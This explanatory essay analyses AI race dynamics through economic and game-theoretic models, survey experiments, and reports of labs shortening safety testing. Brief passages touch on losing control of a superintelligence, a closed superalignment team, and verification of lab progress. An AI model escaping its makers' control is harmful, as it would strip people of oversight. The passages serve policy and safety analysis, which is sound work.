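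Talk of an AI race between the US and China has therefore helped to weaken American rules, and may have weakened the advocates of caution in China. But Americans have been talking about this race since 2017. If the Chinese government still isn't trying to reach AGI first, the talk has not been self-fulfilling there. American companies would be competing for customers and investors whatever politicians said about China.

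People who warn about racing reply that nobody can negotiate an end to a race without admitting that it exists. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, called the race deadly and concluded that developers must coordinate to slow down. Hegseth uses the word differently, and some people use it both ways. Amodei, for example, also signed the statement, and he has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. By September 2026, China was calling the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

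### Who decides, and who ends up with the power

An economist who finds a harmful externality usually looks for the right amount of the activity. Some critics think this skips the question of whether anyone should build AI at all. AI Now, a research institute, argues that the usual stories about AI make its present course seem inevitable, and wants people to contest that course. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the same assumption in the July statement, which justified buying time as a way to "realize AI's potential". He would have asked for an option to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his line-by-line criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

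Pricing the risk also fails to account for consent. Under a Pigouvian tax, a developer whose gains exceeded the expected harm could pay and go ahead, even if some of the people exposed to the danger would not accept it at any price.

The calculation also leaves out power. In the 2013 model, the best outcome is that one team's AI works perfectly, and merging the teams is one way to make that more likely. The model doesn't include how the winner's later decisions would affect the public. Axios reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worry about a few gatekeepers controlling AI, though both would also profit if it spread widely. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) argues that the contest with China already lets private companies embed themselves in public policymaking. Having fewer, safer developers could therefore reduce the risk of an accident but increase the concentration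 of power.

Defenders of the economic account can answer that their account doesn't rule out a ban. If no possible gain would cover the harm, the right amount of the activity is zero. Many of them also agree that companies should not decide. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wants democratic processes to set the pace, and Sam Altman has said that government should make the decisions. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue for giving governments more options before anyone knows whether or when transformative AI will arrive. Those options would be useful both to people who want AI slowed and to people who want it stopped, but they would also give a great deal of power to whoever held office. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) calls it naive to expect careful deliberation from a government whose AI policy depends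 on a few officials and the president's mood.

### Rules for everyone, written by the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the industry they are supposed to control. Critics made this charge against the July statement within days. According to the AI Daily Brief, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it outrageous that the two leading labs wanted global constraints on the entire sector. The entrepreneur Suhail Doshi said governments should regulate a lab that ships an unsafe model and leave the rest of the industry alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signatories for begging the government to stop their own work. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September the White House's former AI adviser similarly asked why companies needed permission to slow down.

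Economic theory gives the critics some support. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $200 million a year. A start-up that expected to earn $150 million a year will stay out of the market. If its entry would have reduced a large rival's profit by $300 million a year, the rule leaves that rival $100 million a year better off, even if the rule prevents no accidents.

Two companies that would like to fix prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other, but the public is better off when they fail to cooperate. Companies' shared wish to compete less therefore doesn't show that less competition would be good for anyone else. Four paying subscribers made much the same argument in court in September 2026. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accused the companies of illegally agreeing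 to slow down, which would make AI subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. One proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf points out that the supervisors are there because the law requires it. He argues that evaluators without government backing, working beside much better-paid engineers, would eventually apply for engineering jobs themselves.

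Defenders reply that one company's pause would achieve little and could hand the lead to someone less careful. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the labs want an independent party to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. The workers' statement also asked for the means to slow down later, and its signatories were individual employees. This defence is only partial, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and just under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic's staff, who benefit if the company does well.

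A rule can enrich its supporters and still save lives, so their motives can't settle the matter. The critics have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in companies that a strict rule might hurt. The design of the rule is more informative. Suppose that one developer's AI scores 100 on a capability scale, another's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year. A rule that halves everyone's speed preserves the 20-point gap and doubles the time the second developer needs to reach the leader's present level. A ceiling of 110 stops the leader after six months and lets the second developer catch up a year later, so an incumbent that wanted protection would prefer the rule that halves speed.

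### Benefits to outsiders

An account of AI's externalities is incomplete if it counts only the harms. Thierer warned in testimony to Congress that overlapping European and state rules would keep Americans from enjoying AI's benefits. Andreessen Horowitz's policy newsletter says AI could make health care, education and transport cheaper. Developers would collect only part of these gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created. By Pigou's reasoning, the benefits that developers don't capture would justify a subsidy.

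Whether developers move too fast therefore depends on whether the expected harm to outsiders exceeds the benefits to them. Suppose that releasing a system a year earlier would bring outsiders $2 trillion in benefits but raise the chance of a catastrophe that would cost them $1,000 trillion. Outsiders would gain from the earlier release if it raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points, an expected harm of $1 trillion, but lose if it raised it by 0.3 points, an expected harm of $3 trillion.

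Defenders can reply that society could still have most of the benefits later, whereas extinction is final, but this doesn't help a patient who dies waiting for a treatment. A better reply is that governments can restrict the most dangerous research while leaving useful products alone. Mowshowitz, who supports the July statement, wants any slowdown to spare drug discovery and self-driving cars. The benefits are also an argument only against delay, so a developer can't use them to justify not spending another few billion dollars on precautions that leave its release date unchanged.

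### When people disagree about the danger

Soares says experts are split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. He says that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, officials would close it at once. Many people outside the field think the risk is far below 2%, and Barnett has argued that such disagreements about the risk explain more of developers' behaviour than bad incentives do.

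The imaginary firm that faced a 10% risk before spending anything on safety shows how much a mistaken belief about risk can matter. When the firm knew the true risk but bore only $500 billion of a $50 trillion loss, it reduced the risk to 0.2%. If it instead bore the entire loss but sincerely believed that the risk without precautions was 0.01%, it would spend only about $1.6 billion (ln 5) on safety. The true risk would then be 2%, ten times as high as when the firm knew the risk but bore only part of the loss.

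Better incentives may make developers' beliefs about risk more accurate, since a developer that had to pay for a catastrophe, or insure against one, would have more reason to find out how likely it was. But tests and accident records provide little evidence about a disaster that has never happened. A binding safety standard would not rely on the developer's estimate of the risk, but the officials who wrote it would need their own.

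## Does a shared catastrophe make rivals slow down?

If a catastrophe would ruin every developer, each has some reason to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would still race unless somebody changed the payoffs, but in a trust dilemma, knowing that the others will hold back might be enough to make each developer do the same.

### Adding a shared loss to an arms race

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, uses the nuclear arms race as its example of a true prisoner's dilemma. Building bombs costs a country 1, and an armed country can take 2 from an unarmed one. A country that arms alone therefore gains 1 while its rival loses 2. If both arm, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses the 1 it spent on bombs. Each country does better by arming, whatever the other does.

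In this example, a bomb poses no danger to its owner. Suppose instead that the weapon brought an expected loss of 3 to both countries as soon as either built it. A country that armed alone would lose 2, so it would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. If the rival armed anyway, the country would lose 4 by arming and 5 by staying unarmed, so it would arm too. The shared danger would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Any expected loss above 1 would do this, but a smaller one would not.

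*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to two countries such as the United States and China. In its model, each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI, but the other still benefits from adopting it. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race.

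Both countries in this model have the same beliefs about the danger. This matters because a shared catastrophe restrains rivals only if they all believe in it. In the arms example, suppose that one country expects a shared loss of 3 and the other expects only 0.5. The second will arm whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will arm as well.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states considering a race to superintelligence are in a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that the first state to build AI far more capable than people would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

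In one illustrative example, two states that hold back get payoffs of 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because of the assumption that even winning the race is far worse than not having one.

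Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on states caring about humanity. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers either outcome a disaster, so it takes the smaller risk and builds. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They put their hopes in verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each state see whether the other has started building.

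### When a bigger disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts from the same shared danger and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Each of two developers has to decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other do it. The system works with probability π and is then worth V to whoever deployed it. If it fails, the disaster costs both developers D. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

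πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival deploy is worth

−(1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A developer does better by going first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that π is 80%, V is 30, I is 10 and D is 100. Deploying is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and letting the rival deploy is worth −20, so the developer deploys even though it expects a loss. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If D were 1,000, the region would extend to 262.5, because a worse disaster raises the prize needed to break even but not the prize needed to make deploying better than letting the rival deploy. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not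 to start one.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. If neither deploys, neither loses anything. In the example, a developer that waits loses 20 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, so waiting is better than deploying if there is more than a 70% chance that the rival will also wait. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, deploying is worth −186 to the developer and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −200, so waiting is better if that chance is more than 7%. A bigger disaster therefore does favor waiting when there is some chance that the rival will wait too. The paper explains why a race will continue if everyone expects it to, but it doesn't show that the rivals could never stop together.

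The same objection applies to its prediction that a "warning shot" (a serious accident that people survive) would not slow the race because the prize would be just as large. Such an accident could also convince each developer that the others were now willing to stop.

The paper has a stronger argument about developers who think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a developer gives its own system an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster is valued at −1,000, the rival's deployment is now worth −300, and the developer needs a 38% chance that the rival will hold back, rather than 7%, before it will wait. The developers who most fear a catastrophe can therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy, if they trust themselves more than their competitors.

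### Stopping when the other side stops

A model with a single decision poorly describes a race that lasts for years. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms racing in continuous time. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but considered an enforceable agreement very hard to reach.

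In their model, each firm improves its technology until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Both firms face a hazard only while at least one of them is advancing. The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever.

Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year, while equal progress by its rival lowers them at 25%. The hazard of catastrophe starts at 10% a year and doubles annually. If its rival has already stopped, the firm gains by continuing only while the hazard is below 40%, because continuing raises all its future profits at 40% a year but risks losing all of them at the hazard rate. It therefore stops after two years, when the hazard reaches 40%.

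Now suppose that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If one stops at two years, the other gains nothing by going on alone, so it stops too. Each firm can predict this, so it knows it can stop without falling behind, and neither goes past two years in any equilibrium. In general, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race cannot go further than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed that its rival, currently level with it, was about to stop. They also prove that the race goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never started. In this example, both limits are two years.

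Even with perfect information, the firms don't get the outcome they want. When they advance together, their profits grow at only 15% a year, because each one's progress hurts the other. They would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 15%, after about seven months. The chance of a catastrophe by then is 7%, compared with 35% after two years. But if one firm stopped at seven months, its rival would carry on, because going on alone would still be profitable. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma between seven months and two years and in a trust dilemma after that, so either description of the race can be right, depending on the level of danger.

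#### Slow news and low trust

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the other keeps racing and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a catastrophe is certain, although there are also equilibria in which they do stop. When the delay is short enough, the race ends in every equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they may go somewhat too far, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

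Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example suggests that news of one firm stopping would have to reach its rival very slowly to keep both racing. If both firms race, a catastrophe comes after one period on average. Stopping together is worth ten times a period's current profits, compared with 1.2 times for racing for ever and 0.7 times for stopping alone beside a rival that never finds out. Because the gain from stopping together is so large, a firm does better by stopping first as long as the news takes less than 15 periods on average.

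Doubts about the rival do more harm. Suppose each firm might be a reckless type that never stops, and news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive. By the paper's formulas, if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%, both race in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, both stopping and racing are possible. Above 17%, a firm can gain by stopping first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows, to below 0.1% at 90% trust.

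These thresholds are less reassuring than they may look, because trust only prevents two sensible firms from ruining each other by mistake. If each firm has a 10% chance of being reckless, there is a 19% chance that at least one is, and in this example a single reckless firm makes a catastrophe certain. Somebody would have to restrain that firm by other means.

Faster news can even make things worse. Two firms that plan to stop on the same day may each be tempted to keep going until they have proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what they lose by waiting. When each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is rational, a simultaneous stop can work if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, but not if it arrives sooner. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow only if the delay is below about 0.6 periods.

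These results all assume that a stop is permanent and ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider systems that stay dangerous after their developers stop improving them. In that case, stopping only keeps a firm from adding to the risk, so a high but constant hazard will not end the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have little to lose by continuing.

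### Keeping pace with safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again, and existing systems can remain dangerous. The hazard depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of a safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If two firms pace, deliberately slowing down so that safety can keep up, they advance along the threshold and face no risk.

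Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the rate at which it discounts future profits. Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the most advanced system is beyond the threshold. Starting level with the threshold, pacing together for ever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

times current profits, and racing together is worth

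1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the two firms give up together. If its rival never slows down, a leader that stays on the threshold avoids the hazard but gives up its own growth at a rate of (1 − g)α, so it gains by slowing down for a while if λ is greater than that rate.

The table uses the earlier values of 40% for α and 25% for β, with a discount rate of 20% a year and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 7.5% and 20% a year.

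| Hazard beyond the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 8.0 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 8.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% a year | 3.3 | 8.0 | Pacing only |

The middle row is a trust dilemma. The top row is not a dilemma, because both firms prefer to race. Their payoffs include only their own lost profits, so even a hazard of 5% a year, which would alarm almost anyone else, doesn't give them enough reason to slow down. A shared catastrophe can therefore align rivals' interests without aligning them with the public's.

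Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 3% and 8%. Pacing also depends on the starting point. When the most advanced system is only slightly beyond the threshold, a leader may pause until its rival catches up, and then the two advance together. When the system is far beyond the threshold, the pause would last so long that the firms prefer to keep racing. A hazard high enough to sustain pacing early on may therefore not restore it later.

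Secrecy makes breaking the pace more attractive. Companies can train and use models internally before outsiders know about them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag and keep it even if its rival races as soon as it finds out. With the numbers in the table's middle row, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 20 months under their formula. If the hazard is 8% a year instead of 10%, the limit is less than four months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, although the firms could also both race.

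They conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance to evaluators such as METR working inside the companies. Even evaluators with no power to punish anyone would help, because they would shorten the time in which a firm could pull ahead unseen.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Rivals might race because each wants to win or because each ignores part of the danger that its speed creates for the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to separate these two causes. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each of N labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time, and V is how much one more month of delay would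 reduce the total hazard.

Consider a lab that arrives one month earlier than planned while its rivals keep to their schedules. It gains in two ways:

- It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth its monthly discount rate, r.
- It improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much an early arrival counts. If all the labs are otherwise level, the month raises its chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N². If the prize makes up a share π of everything the labs together stand to gain, the lab's expected payoff rises by a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N.

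The earlier arrival also adds to the danger, but only one of the N labs has sped up, so it adds V/N. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the hazard by at least this much. The threshold is much lower for a rule that binds every lab at once. If all the labs arrive a month later, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the labs together count the whole hazard, so they should accept the delay whenever V is at least r.

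Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of what the labs stand to gain. With κ at 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning. The racing hurdle is then 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Of that 8.25%, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard externality (each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds) and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

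| | Computing power used for capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% alone | Its rivals use 35% | Differs between labs | 57% |
| Labs race but have no contest to win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The racing labs' 50% research share is also assumed, and Gan chose κ to make the model reproduce it. Discounting and the hazard externality together account for a hurdle of only 0.75% a month, so the contest had to account for the rest. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how badly real companies want to win.

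The split also depends on whether one removes the contest or the externality first. If each lab counted all the danger that its own speed adds, its hurdle would be 2.75% a month, with 2.5 points coming from the contest. The contest accounts for 7.5 points in the original split only because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger, which triples the effect of every private gain. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, and the last 39% if it is removed after the externality. Gan's average of the two is 65%.

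The results are less dramatic if the assumed racing risk is 25%. A common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed before the externality and 20% if it is removed after. The average is 44%, so the externality explains more than half of the gap. If the assumed risk is below about 12%, the labs would put more than half of their computing power into capabilities research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates are 5% to 10%. With those estimates, the model can explain a fast race without a commercial contest.

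In every version, the common rule serves the labs' joint interest, because the model leaves out customers and outsiders' losses. The rule is also extremely strict. If the labs can delay AGI by at most 12 months, the best common rule reduces the risk only from 75% to 47%.

A lab that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Its two rivals slow a little because it is now a weaker competitor, but they still race each other. They also set their speed once and cannot promise to stop if another lab does. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, one firm's stop can end the whole race if the other sees it soon enough. The effect of one company's pause therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals are watching and would rather stop too.

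### Knowing where a rival is, and knowing that it has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency can be reconciled with the 2013 race model, even though teams in that model took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities. Those teams set their safety levels only once, so they could not respond to a rival's restraint with their own. The firms in the 2026 models learn what a rival is doing in time to respond, so each can make its restraint conditional on the other's.

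Inspectors would find it hard, though possible in principle, to confirm that a lab was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how good its models were, because repeated measurements of capability are an obvious way to check speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the danger of revealing capability. Monitoring reduces the pressure to race while it shows that a rival is far from the finish. Near the end, the weaker side may learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and it may then deploy a system that isn't ready.

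States also dislike inspections because they can expose secrets that would weaken a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring has to prove compliance without exposing such secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could meet this condition, since such a project would look different from most civilian AI work and the economy would not yet depend on it. States could also keep the computers that train large models away from those that run military systems. Katzke and Futerman are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in general. Their case is stronger for a separate government project than for superintelligence developed by the same companies, and in the same data centres, that serve ordinary customers.

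Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. The labs then share a single frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. The externality disappears too, because each lab's research moves every lab forward. A lab that contributes 1/N of the shared research brings the common arrival date forward by 1/N of the total effect and raises the common hazard by the same fraction. The fractions cancel, which leaves V = r, the same condition as under a common rule. With the 75% input, the labs would slow down as much as they would if the rule were imposed on them.

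In Gan's model, open publication removes a lab's reason to hurry, because a discovery gives the lab no advantage over its rivals. This is surprising, since people usually expect open publication to speed up research. For this to work, publication has to be complete and immediate. If labs publish after a delay, each discovery still gives its owner a head start, so they have some reason to race. If they keep some research private, they have a reason to hurry with that part. Publishing safety findings, or reporting how much computing power goes to safety, doesn't have the same effect, because neither reveals the discoveries that put a lab ahead.

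The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing their own. Sharing only among domestic labs would avoid this, but someone would have to keep the findings from leaking abroad. Gan's proof also doesn't show how to make a lab publish a discovery that would be worth more to the lab if kept secret.

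## What experiments and company behaviour show

The firms in these models know their payoffs and work out their best strategy. Han, who had developed evolutionary versions of the 2013 race model, also studied how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to play online as rival technology companies.

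### People racing for a prize

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player's company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

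At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers faced no such risk, and a winner's setback did not affect the rival. Because players risked only their own earnings, the experiment measures behaviour under competitive pressure, not willingness to harm others.

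Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. They preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict Unsafe choices. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on. It also shows two expected payoffs, calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

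| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Payoff to each if both always choose Unsafe | Payoff from one Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 99 |

Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 each. A single Unsafe choice breaks the tie and pays well at every level of risk, which may be one reason the maximum risk mattered so little. But repeated Unsafe choices are far more costly at 90% than at 60%, so the higher maximum should have restrained people at least somewhat. Perhaps they cared more about winning than about the danger, or perhaps, with only a few pounds at stake, they didn't calculate the risk.

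People did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10%. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, after the first results had surprised them. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex and allowed for paired players influencing each other.

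The claim in the study's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest finding from these analyses is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. The estimates imply that a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is much weaker. Four regressions include a player's position in the race, and the predicted effect is statistically significant in only one, by a narrow margin (p = 0.048). Even in that regression, players who were behind took more risks only if their own last choice had been Safe. If it had been Unsafe, the estimates suggest they took slightly fewer.

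A player's position also depends on their earlier choices, since players who are behind have usually chosen Safe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

They also point out that every participant had a rival. They varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment cannot show that people without a rival would have taken more care. Some probably wouldn't have, because Unsafe paid more in every round. A version in which some people developed the technology alone, for the same money and at the same risk, would help answer the question.

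### AI models and role-players in the same position

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. In a version with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

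These results may not reflect strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. They also replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories. The stories changed the model's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the payoffs were identical. A model's low rate of Unsafe choices is therefore poor evidence that it would be careful in a real race.

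Role-play gives players a much wider choice of actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, all trying to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as the steam engine did. Players representing companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until near the end of the game. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually broke the agreement.

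In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy its system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, although many players already knew about the risks of AI. This result rests on the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was built to produce a race. Its designers arranged for companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early, and a roll of the dice decided whether a deployed system was safe. After more than four hours of play, a team may want to see how the dice fall. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no sessions without rivals for comparison.

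### When a rival releases a better model

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In April 2025, testers had only days to examine its more capable successor, o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the work said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had also promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training models further to see how dangerous they could become, but it had reportedly done this only with older and weaker models.

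Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to automated testing. Automation could explain why tests took less time, but not why the people doing them thought they had become less thorough. OpenAI's later record somewhat supports its position. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked it first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI's rivals grew stronger, but it also gained better tools and two more years of experience, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of these changes.

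There had also been complaints that GPT-4o's launch in 2024 left safety staff little time for tests, according to Windows Central, which doesn't link the hurry to a rival's release. OpenAI also closed its only team devoted to controlling future superhuman systems. Trout cites the closure as evidence that competition leads companies to neglect catastrophic risks. But Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, had left after disagreeing with its leaders about safety strategy, so the closure may have had more to do with management than with competition.

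The link between a company's decisions and a rival's is easier to see in late 2025. About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Google had declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier. According to a report by The Verge, reproduced by techyes, OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, denied that the release was a direct result of the code red.

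Both accounts could be true. A company can't develop a new model from scratch in three weeks, so Gemini 3 could have affected when GPT-5.2 came out but not whether OpenAI built it. The Verge also noted that OpenAI's release dates often shift because of technical problems or a shortage of servers. Altman's memo delayed other projects, including advertising, and the reports don't mention OpenAI taking time or staff away from safety. The episode is good evidence that a rival's release changes a company's priorities, but the earlier launch doesn't show that testing or other safety work suffered.

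### Why timing proves little

AI companies release models so often that almost any launch comes soon after a rival's. Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which releases a model every 60 days on its own schedule. Even if no company reacted to the others, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one rival had released a model in the two weeks before any given launch. Journalists also have more reason to write about a rushed test than about one that ran its full course, so a collection of news stories will exaggerate how often companies rush tests.

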